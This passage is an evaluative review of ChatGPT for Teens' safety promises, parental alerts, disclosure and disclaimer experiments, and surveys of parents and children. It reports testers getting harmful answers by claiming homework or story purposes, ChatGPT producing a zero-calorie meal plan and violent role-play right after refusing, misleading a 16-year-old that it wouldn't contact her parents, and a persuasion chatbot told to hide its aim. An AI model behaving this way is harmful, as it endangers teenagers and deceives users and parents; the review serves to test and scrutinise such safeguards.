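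The November results count against the institute's theory, because the British and Irish accounts were also new and their parents got alerts within minutes. They fit OpenAI's explanation better, since the group had waited a day, but a three-hour delay can't explain why the American and Canadian parents got no alerts. The cause could be a difference between countries, an inconsistent detector, or a reviewer's decision, but four accounts are far too few to tell. Even if every account had the same chance of triggering an alert, two out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%.

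If OpenAI is right about the three hours, it had omitted an important limit from its instructions to parents. A mother who links the accounts in the evening because she is frightened for her daughter would assume the alerts work that night. OpenAI added the requirement to a help page only after the institute's test.

The alerts may arrive faster now than they did in November 2025. When Common Sense Media tested them that month, they took at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. But the alerts the institute received in 2026 didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell how recent the danger was. The institute also points to mental health apps made for teenagers, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

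Testers have trouble deciding what counts as a missed alert, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what should trigger one. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the November findings, reports the campaigning group's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That seems too harsh if it includes the drug questions, since drug use isn't on OpenAI's list of reasons for an alert. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had announced alerts on that subject in August.

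ChatGPT can also mislead teenagers about the alerts. In one of the institute's tests, it told a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although her account was linked and notifications were on. The statement may be literally true, since a separate system and OpenAI's staff handle the alerts. But a teenager deciding what to confide would reasonably take it to mean her parents won't find out.

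### Other promises in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, a set of extra rules and features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

| What OpenAI says | What the testers found |
|---|---|
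| ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings | It named a favorite color and said it liked the variety of its chats with the user |
| It should not take part in violent role-play in the first person, even if the scene is not graphic | It refused one such scene, then began narrating it in the next sentence |
| It takes extra care with sexual and romantic role-play | It refused every direct request, but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the user's partner |
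| Reminders may encourage breaks | Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages |
| Homework reminders can steer a student toward Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers | The reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then did the homework every time |
| Parents can choose when new chats start in Study mode | Chats did start in it, but a teenager could leave by deleting the word "@study" |
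| OpenAI may predict that a user is under 18 | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version, even after testers said they were 13 |

Few of these results prove that OpenAI said anything false. The company says that reminders "may" encourage breaks, and two reminders are enough to make that true. Its description of Study mode is also accurate, because the company promises only that chats will start in that mode. But a parent could easily assume from the name "Study Hours" that a child can't leave Study mode, when the child can do so by deleting one word.

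The results on feelings and violent role-play are clearer failures. OpenAI had written down what ChatGPT shouldn't do, and the testers got it to do those things without much effort.

The age test could matter most to parents who haven't linked accounts. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but the account never moved to the teen version. A parent who saw such an answer might conclude that the protections were on.

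The institute gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. But the institute found some of the content good. ChatGPT refused to tell a girl with an eating disorder how little she could eat, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician.

OpenAI replied that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work. ABC News points out that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses industry funding and says the institute has complete editorial independence. Since the rating was harsh, there is little reason to suspect that the funding made it lenient toward OpenAI.

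### How often harmful answers happen

*Safety Not Found*, a report by a campaigning group, also rated ChatGPT's answers to its four supposed 13-year-olds. It rated 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Researchers then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming they needed the answer for homework or a story. By the end, they had harmful answers to 98 of the 120 questions (82%).

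The group defined harm broadly, to include instructions, encouragement and other information that could enable dangerous behavior, as well as answers that made the behavior seem normal or attractive, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). An answer with such content counted as harmful even if it also contained a warning or a helpline. This rule is defensible because a disclaimer can leave the content just as dangerous. In one case, ChatGPT said it couldn't create menus with extremely low calorie limits, then produced hypothetical ones, including one for a day with no calories.

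OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and objected that researchers don't apply this method consistently across AI products. That objection is weaker here than it would be against a claim that ChatGPT is worse than its competitors, because the finding is about whether ChatGPT does what OpenAI promised.

Both percentages describe answers to test questions, not teenagers' conversations in general. If one in 1,000 of teenagers' messages resembled the test questions, and ChatGPT answered 41% of those harmfully, about four answers in 10,000 would be harmful. If one message in 100,000 did, it would be about four in a million. Only OpenAI could estimate how often teenagers ask such questions.

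For some families, however, the test questions may be close to ordinary use. Half of the first answers about eating disorders were harmful. The parent of a child with an eating disorder can learn more from that figure than from a tiny average, though it is based on only 40 answers.

The test may also understate some dangers, because researchers opened a new conversation for every question. In October 2025, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but that its safeguards weakened in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios. Long conversations are probably common among the teenagers who depend on ChatGPT most.

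Users who get a harmful answer can report it to OpenAI, but they may not hear back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an earlier test of this channel. OpenAI may have acted on reports it didn't answer, but without a reply, the person who complained has no way of knowing.

### Whether a fault survives an update

Test results may stop applying when a company updates its product. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6 in October, so teenagers may already be using a different model from the one the institute tested in August and September.

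The campaigning group has published several tests of ChatGPT, but they don't show a trend. In August 2025, it rated more than half of 1,200 answers dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The figure for October 2026 was lower, at 41%, but that test covered far fewer answers, and a different choice of questions could also explain the drop. A comparison that gave two models the same 120 prompts is more informative. In it, GPT-5 was more likely than the older GPT-4o to continue risky conversations and give harmful answers, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, although OpenAI had promoted its newer models as safer.

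The Youth AI Safety Institute made the most detailed comparison, running the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Some faults hardly changed. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Its answers to the 201 messages that warranted a referral changed more:

| What the answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
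|---|---|---|
| Urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |

The last change amounts to about six answers and could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotlines is larger. On depression, the share of answers that included one fell from 63% to 3%, although on drug use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also stopped asking most of its safety questions, such as whether the teenager was feeling faint. Nearly every answer contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. Its answers became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade reading level to a tenth-grade one.

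The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences in the answers. The cause matters little to a parent, though. OpenAI had announced "stronger built-in safety protections", but answers to teenagers in crisis were better in some ways and worse in others.

Toys raise the same problem, and their makers say they are suitable for younger children. In 2025, the US consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale after what it described as a safety review. Parents can't tell from PIRG's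 findings how the bear now on sale behaves.

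## Experiments: do disclosures change what people believe and do?

An accurate statement about an AI product may not change what its readers believe or do. To test this, researchers randomly choose who sees the statement, then compare the groups. In the experiments so far, telling people they were talking to an AI changed very little, but telling them what the chatbot was trying to achieve changed a lot. Warnings about errors have had mixed results.

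### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot set up to change their minds. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's rule on identity notices began to apply. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, then rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model instructed to argue for the policy using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that its purpose was to persuade.

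One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's official badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Their banner read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, because its server was not sent any information about which notice a participant had seen.

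| What people saw | Average shift toward the policy | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 98% |
| Identity notice | 13.1 points | 99% |
| Identity notice, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 99% |

An ordinary significance test can't show that the identity notice did nothing, since an experiment can easily miss a small effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the notice as practically equivalent to no notice if it changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested whether the data ruled out both a decrease and an increase of at least that size, which would mean the true effect was smaller.

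Adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval is inside the limits, so the data rule out an effect beyond them in either direction. The notice might still have changed attitudes by a point or two, but not by much more.

The last column of the table suggests why. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including the people who saw no notice. Of those people, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. People probably didn't overlook the notice, since 97.8% of the second group recalled it. The result fits the theory of persuasion knowledge, because people learned nothing new from the notice. An identity notice might still help someone like Mr. Wongbandue, who believed he was talking to a real person.

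The third group did learn something new, and the fuller disclosure they saw reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). They mentally argued more with the chatbot, felt about five points colder toward it on a 100-point scale, and thought less of the campaign behind it. They weren't significantly angrier, and they didn't cut the conversation short.

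A smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, though. The experiment measured how far people moved, not whether they had good reasons to, and a chatbot that argued for a sensible policy with accurate evidence might lose just as much influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe an earlier experiment with the same instructions, in which a fact-checking program rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate. People have good reason to be wary of such a chatbot, but knowing its aim doesn't help them tell which claims are false.

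Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention several other limits:

- They tested the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim as a package, so they can't say which part mattered.
- They picked policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive.
- They used one model and one style of argument, and only UK adults.
- People may get used to the disclosure and stop reacting to it.
- A company could misstate its aims, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

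Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of chat. Outside an experiment, some people would leave as soon as they saw that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion, so the disclosure might reduce persuasion more than the experiment could measure.

### How to measure reliance

A warning about errors can also do harm if it leads people to reject correct answers. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people accept an AI's wrong answers, called over-reliance, separately from how often they accept its right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) did this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by having people answer each question alone, then read the AI's advice and answer again. They counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees with the advice has no decision to make.

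| | The person follows the advice | The person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Following would improve the answer | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS) |
| Following would not improve the answer | Negative LLM reliance (NL) | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

They calculated three measures from these counts:

- **Relative LLM reliance** = PL / (PL + NS). This is the share of good advice that people follow.
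- **Relative self-reliance** = PS / (PS + NL). This is the share of bad advice that people reject.
- **Appropriate reliance ratio** = relative LLM reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance). This compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they tossed a coin. A higher ratio is better, but it can be misleading on its own. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, which is higher than the 1.8 of someone who follows 90% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, even though the first person ignores 90% of the good advice.

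### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants saw advice from GPT-4o, and the researchers made sure that good and bad advice appeared about equally often. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate answers.

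A control group saw the advice without changes. A second group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, which began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been less certain, and a fourth got the reasoning without the final answer. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Appropriate reliance ratio |
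|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice, although the increase could easily be due to chance. The other two changes made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice, but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice.

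None of the changes significantly improved the ratio on the jars. If reliance means moving more than halfway toward the AI's estimate, the disclaimer raised the ratio only from 1.32 to 1.38. Leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all toward a helpful estimate from 91% in the control group to 67%.

The disclaimer's success is one positive result from six comparisons, covering three changes on two tasks. If none of the changes worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26%. People who saw the disclaimer also didn't give significantly more correct final answers than the control group. The result is encouraging, but other researchers should repeat the test before a regulator relies on the finding.

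The effect of a warning also depends on how often the advice is right, so a warning that helps people use a poor chatbot could make them worse at using a good one. In the experiment, good and bad advice were about equally common, and people who saw the highlighting made the right decision slightly more often than the control group, about 57% of the time against 55%. If the advice had been right in nine out of ten disagreements, and people had followed good and bad advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the control group would have decided correctly 64% of the time, the disclaimer group 70%, and the highlighting group 53%.

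Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. Among those who followed the advice, only people who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

### ChatGPT's own warning

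The disclaimer in that experiment was longer than the notice ChatGPT shows. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the actual wording: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three cases, each of which fit two illnesses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

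The title claims more than this experiment shows. The estimated odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or doubled them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's much larger experiment does support a conclusion of "practically no effect". The students here also gave the advice about half the weight that people typically give to advice in such experiments, which left the warning little room to reduce it further. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the experiment can't show whether students were right to keep their first choice.

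Another trial suggests that even long training doesn't remove the problem. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Their diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse when the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But if these errors can mislead doctors with that much training, a one-line warning under the message box is unlikely to be enough for their patients.

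The June 2026 research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* looked at chatbots that organizations offer to their customers and staff. It found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

Some experiments on disclaimers are too small to settle anything. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was none, so the question can't have measured only the effect of a disclaimer. The difference of 0.28 would have a margin of error of about 0.37 even if every rating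 came from a different person. The paper concludes that people may read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and so trust the AI more, an idea worth testing in a larger experiment.

### Telling users how sure the model is

A chatbot could indicate how likely each answer is to be right instead of attaching the same disclaimer to all of them. Models produce some information about that likelihood. When a model chooses between options A and B, it assigns a probability to each, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence.

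Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches users. About 300 people read answers from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by how the answers sounded. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

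Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time.

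Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Answers that opened with "I am not sure" made people less confident. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a chatbot that expresses uncertainty when its confidence is low. In these cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right and were better at spotting wrong ones.

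But participants' own answers didn't improve. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. They had little relevant knowledge of their own, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one.

The models in that experiment are old, but there is still a difference between estimating how often a model is wrong and identifying which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that gets 25% of answers wrong and estimates that rate correctly. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. If it attached warnings instead, more than half of its correct answers would carry one, and users might soon stop paying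 attention.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 people. Participants saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whatever indicator they saw.

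Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason the effects were small. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant how much of the answer was right, or how much of it came from the source. One person assumed a confident chatbot had already checked its work and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the same interview. A company that displayed "85% confidence" would therefore need to say what the 85% refers to. Warren and colleagues did this work with Meta, which has a commercial interest in the results, although small effects wouldn't obviously help any company sell its product.

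None of these experiments gave people separate error rates for different types of question, as the earlier worked example did. Erlei and colleagues' accuracy label came closer, but people used it to choose a system rather than to decide which of its answers to check.

### Explanations and sources

Companies can also give users something to check an answer against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and an invented AI called Theta. Each person answered eight questions about obscure facts, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

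| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. With neither, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded plausible.

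Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

Sources worked even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Part of this difference may be because careful people click more. Kim and colleagues used sources that were real and relevant. A chatbot that invents its references could gain credibility with anyone who doesn't click on them.

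### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between experiments may come from whether people could check the answer. A logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so someone who sees "verify this information" can reread the question and find the flaw in the advice. Someone judging how many chickpeas are in a photograph can't count the hidden ones. This would explain why the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment helped with the logic questions but not with the chickpeas.

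Explanations follow a similar pattern. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions and found that explanations helped people follow right answers and recover from wrong ones. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A reader can check an argument about a logic puzzle step by step, but has to trust a claim about the water content of skin.

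How much people already trust the AI also matters. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust across the board should therefore help when the chatbot is wrong and hurt when it is right. It may have no effect on people who already have very little trust in the AI, such as Kıyak and colleagues' medical students.

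The experiments also measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues found that a disclosure can change what people think about a chatbot without changing what they do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions on policies, where facts alone rarely settle who is right, so their result doesn't predict whether knowing a company's aim would help someone choose a better hotel or loan.

### Reminders and lonely users

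Accurate reminders that a chatbot isn't human could upset people who use companion chatbots for comfort. Laws in New York and California require these reminders regularly, but in a February 2026 opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that they may be ineffective or even harmful.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* presents researchers' argument that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could have the opposite of its intended effect. It could also hurt people who feel isolated, by telling them again that their one source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme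 case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a similar wish.

The first part of the argument has reasonable support. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the identity notice changed how warmly they felt toward it by no more than about five points in either direction. But they had short political conversations with a chatbot that was new to them, not months of nightly talks with a companion.

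The claim of harm has much weaker support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run a trial of reminders, and a final message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. They are careful about this themselves, and want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

Trials of companion chatbots give some reason to doubt that reminders would take away much comfort. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new university students either texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French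 adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may even leave people lonelier. If so, a reminder that prompted someone to call a friend could do some good.

However, averages can hide large differences between users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of talking to a companion with 21 days of word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants. But people who wanted social connection tended to see the companion as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. A reminder might help or harm this group most.

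None of these trials randomly assigned reminders, so they can't settle the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign adult users of a companion to get a reminder in every session, every three hours or never, then measure their loneliness and their time with other people over several weeks. They would need to watch participants closely and stop if anyone seemed to be in danger. They could also test Laestadius's suggestion that companies should pause reminders at some moments to protect users' mental health. Pausing them during a conversation about suicide sounds sensible, but it would depend on the same imperfect software that companies use to detect a crisis.

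### What short online tasks leave out

Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Someone who asks ChatGPT 20 questions a day could see its notice more than 7,000 times a year. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, or if a chatbot shows them only when errors are especially likely.

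People might also learn from experience which answers to trust, but only if they find out when the chatbot was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an unreliable assistant when they got feedback on what was true. In a second experiment, which gave no feedback, a helpful assistant was no more persuasive in the final rounds than an unhelpful one. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get such feedback.

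Short tasks can also make warnings look less useful than they are. Kim and colleagues let people click on Theta's sources but asked them not to search the internet, and Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources at all. These rules make the results easier to interpret, but they prevent people from doing what a notice like "Check important info" recommends. At home, the same people could look up a reference or call a pharmacist, but they might also be less careful without a researcher watching or a bonus for right answers.

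The main experiments on disclosure tested adults. Warren and colleagues interviewed three teenagers aged 16 or 17, far too few to show how teenagers in general understand a confidence score. Nearly all the adults in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study recognized an AI without a disclosure notice, but a six-year-old with a talking teddy bear might not. Even a child who can repeat that the bear is a computer may not understand that it can make things up or that a company can store what the child says.

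Longer experiments are feasible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation, and found no significant effects of either on loneliness or dependence. A chatbot company could run a similar but longer test of disclosures by showing some adult users the current notice and others a specific one, such as "This answer contains references, which are sometimes invented". It could then measure how often each group opened the references and whether any difference lasted for six months.

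## Surveys and interviews: what users, teenagers and parents know

Most experiments on disclosure have involved adults, but researchers have surveyed thousands of children and parents about what they know about chatbots and want from them. Many parents don't know that their child uses one, so they have no reason to look for its safety settings. Many children think AI is more reliable than it is. When pollsters list possible protections, parents want nearly all of them.

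### What parents know about their children's use

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. One question to parents began "As far as you know", and 28% of them weren't sure (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Two surveys published in 2026 also compared parents with children. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026) covers about 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 and 2,000 parents in the United States and Australia. The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Interface, a Berlin nonprofit.

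| Survey | Children's ages | What it asked about | Children who said yes | Parents who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, US | 13–17 | Ever using chatbots | 64% | 51% |
| Family Online Safety Institute, US and Australia | 10–17 | Using generative AI in the past week | 38% | 27% |
| The News International, France | 11–12 | Using general AI tools every week | 40% | 26% |

The questions differ too much to show which country's parents are best informed. (The French article also leaves it unclear whether the 26% refers to all parents or only to those whose children use the tools.)

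The 13-point gap in Pew's survey means that at least 13 of every 64 teenage chatbot users, or about a fifth, had a parent who didn't know they used chatbots. This is a minimum because some parents probably said yes although their teen doesn't use chatbots, which would partly offset the number who missed real use. Many of the parents who didn't know may have been unsure rather than wrong, since only 18% of all parents said their teen doesn't use chatbots.

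Some users are younger than companies allow. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds.

Parents' approval depends on what the chatbot is for. About eight in ten told Pew Research Center they would be OK with their teen using one to search for information, and about six in ten approved of using one for help with schoolwork. Only 18% approved of using one for emotional support or advice, although the figure was three in ten in lower-income households. Among teenagers, 12% told Pew they had used chatbots for this purpose.

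Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) suggests that such conversations are more common. It surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and 37% of those who use AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed, had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. Use may have grown since Pew's survey, but the difference in wording probably matters too. A girl who asks ChatGPT what to say to a friend after an argument is discussing a personal problem, but she might not call it emotional support. Her parents might not either, so they might not connect a notice that a chatbot "isn't designed for emotional support" with that conversation.

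### How many families use parental controls

The Family Online Safety Institute reports that 68% of families with access to a smartphone have at least one rule about using it, and 49% have parental controls on the device. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 29% of parents there use no parental controls.

Neither figure measures how many parents have linked their ChatGPT account to their child's. The share is probably lower, because a parent has to know both that the child uses ChatGPT and that the accounts can be linked. Linking also can't cover a child who uses ChatGPT without signing in. Controls on the child's phone don't apply to other devices, and 44% of the children who use AI told Common Sense Media that they use it on a school computer or tablet.

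Families who have controls seem happy with them. Depending on the control, 81% to 86% of parents and children told the Family Online Safety Institute that it works. But parents can't easily tell whether alerts work, because getting no alert could mean that the child is fine or that the alert failed, as it did on the new accounts the Youth AI Safety Institute tested.

The Family Online Safety Institute didn't weight its survey answers to match the population, so the results describe the people who took part, not whole countries. The institute's members include Google and TikTok, which have an interest in how the public sees parental controls.

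### What children believe about AI

Common Sense Media also tested what children know by asking whether three statements were true or false.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots might use what you tell them for training | True | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| AI can tell true things from false things | False | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| AI is responsible for what it says | False | 32% | 40% | 28% |

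Of the children who gave an answer to the second statement, 45% were right, slightly worse than guessing. Children who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works were barely more likely than the rest to choose the right answer (37% did). Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot, but no more likely to answer correctly.

The second statement is a rough test, though, because a child who answered "true" may have meant "most of the time", and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that chatbots can often tell true from false. A question about a specific limit, such as whether chatbots sometimes invent books, would better show whether children know what to check.

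A child who mistakenly thinks the AI is responsible for a harmful answer might complain to the chatbot and accept its apology, and the company might never hear about the problem.

Children did best on the statement about training, although only 24% were sure it was true. Children who know about training might still not know that a person may read a chat or that a chatbot may remember it later, and none of the three statements covered either point. In a separate survey of parents and of children aged 12 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 84% of parents and 76% of children worry about AI misusing children's data. People can have this worry without knowing what a company collects or which setting would stop it.

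### Saying that you check

*Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 77% of the more than 6,000 British teenagers Google surveyed said they always or often stop to consider whether they can trust what they find online. This is much more reassuring than Common Sense Media's 35%, but it measures what teenagers say about their habits, and the question covered everything they find online, not just chatbot answers.

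People can consider whether to trust something and still get it wrong. Internet Matters (2026), a British online-safety group, reports that 27% of children said they had believed a fake or AI-generated story, and another 41% thought they might have. Those figures also rely on self-reports and leave out anyone who was fooled and never found out. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source, which is another reason for doubt.

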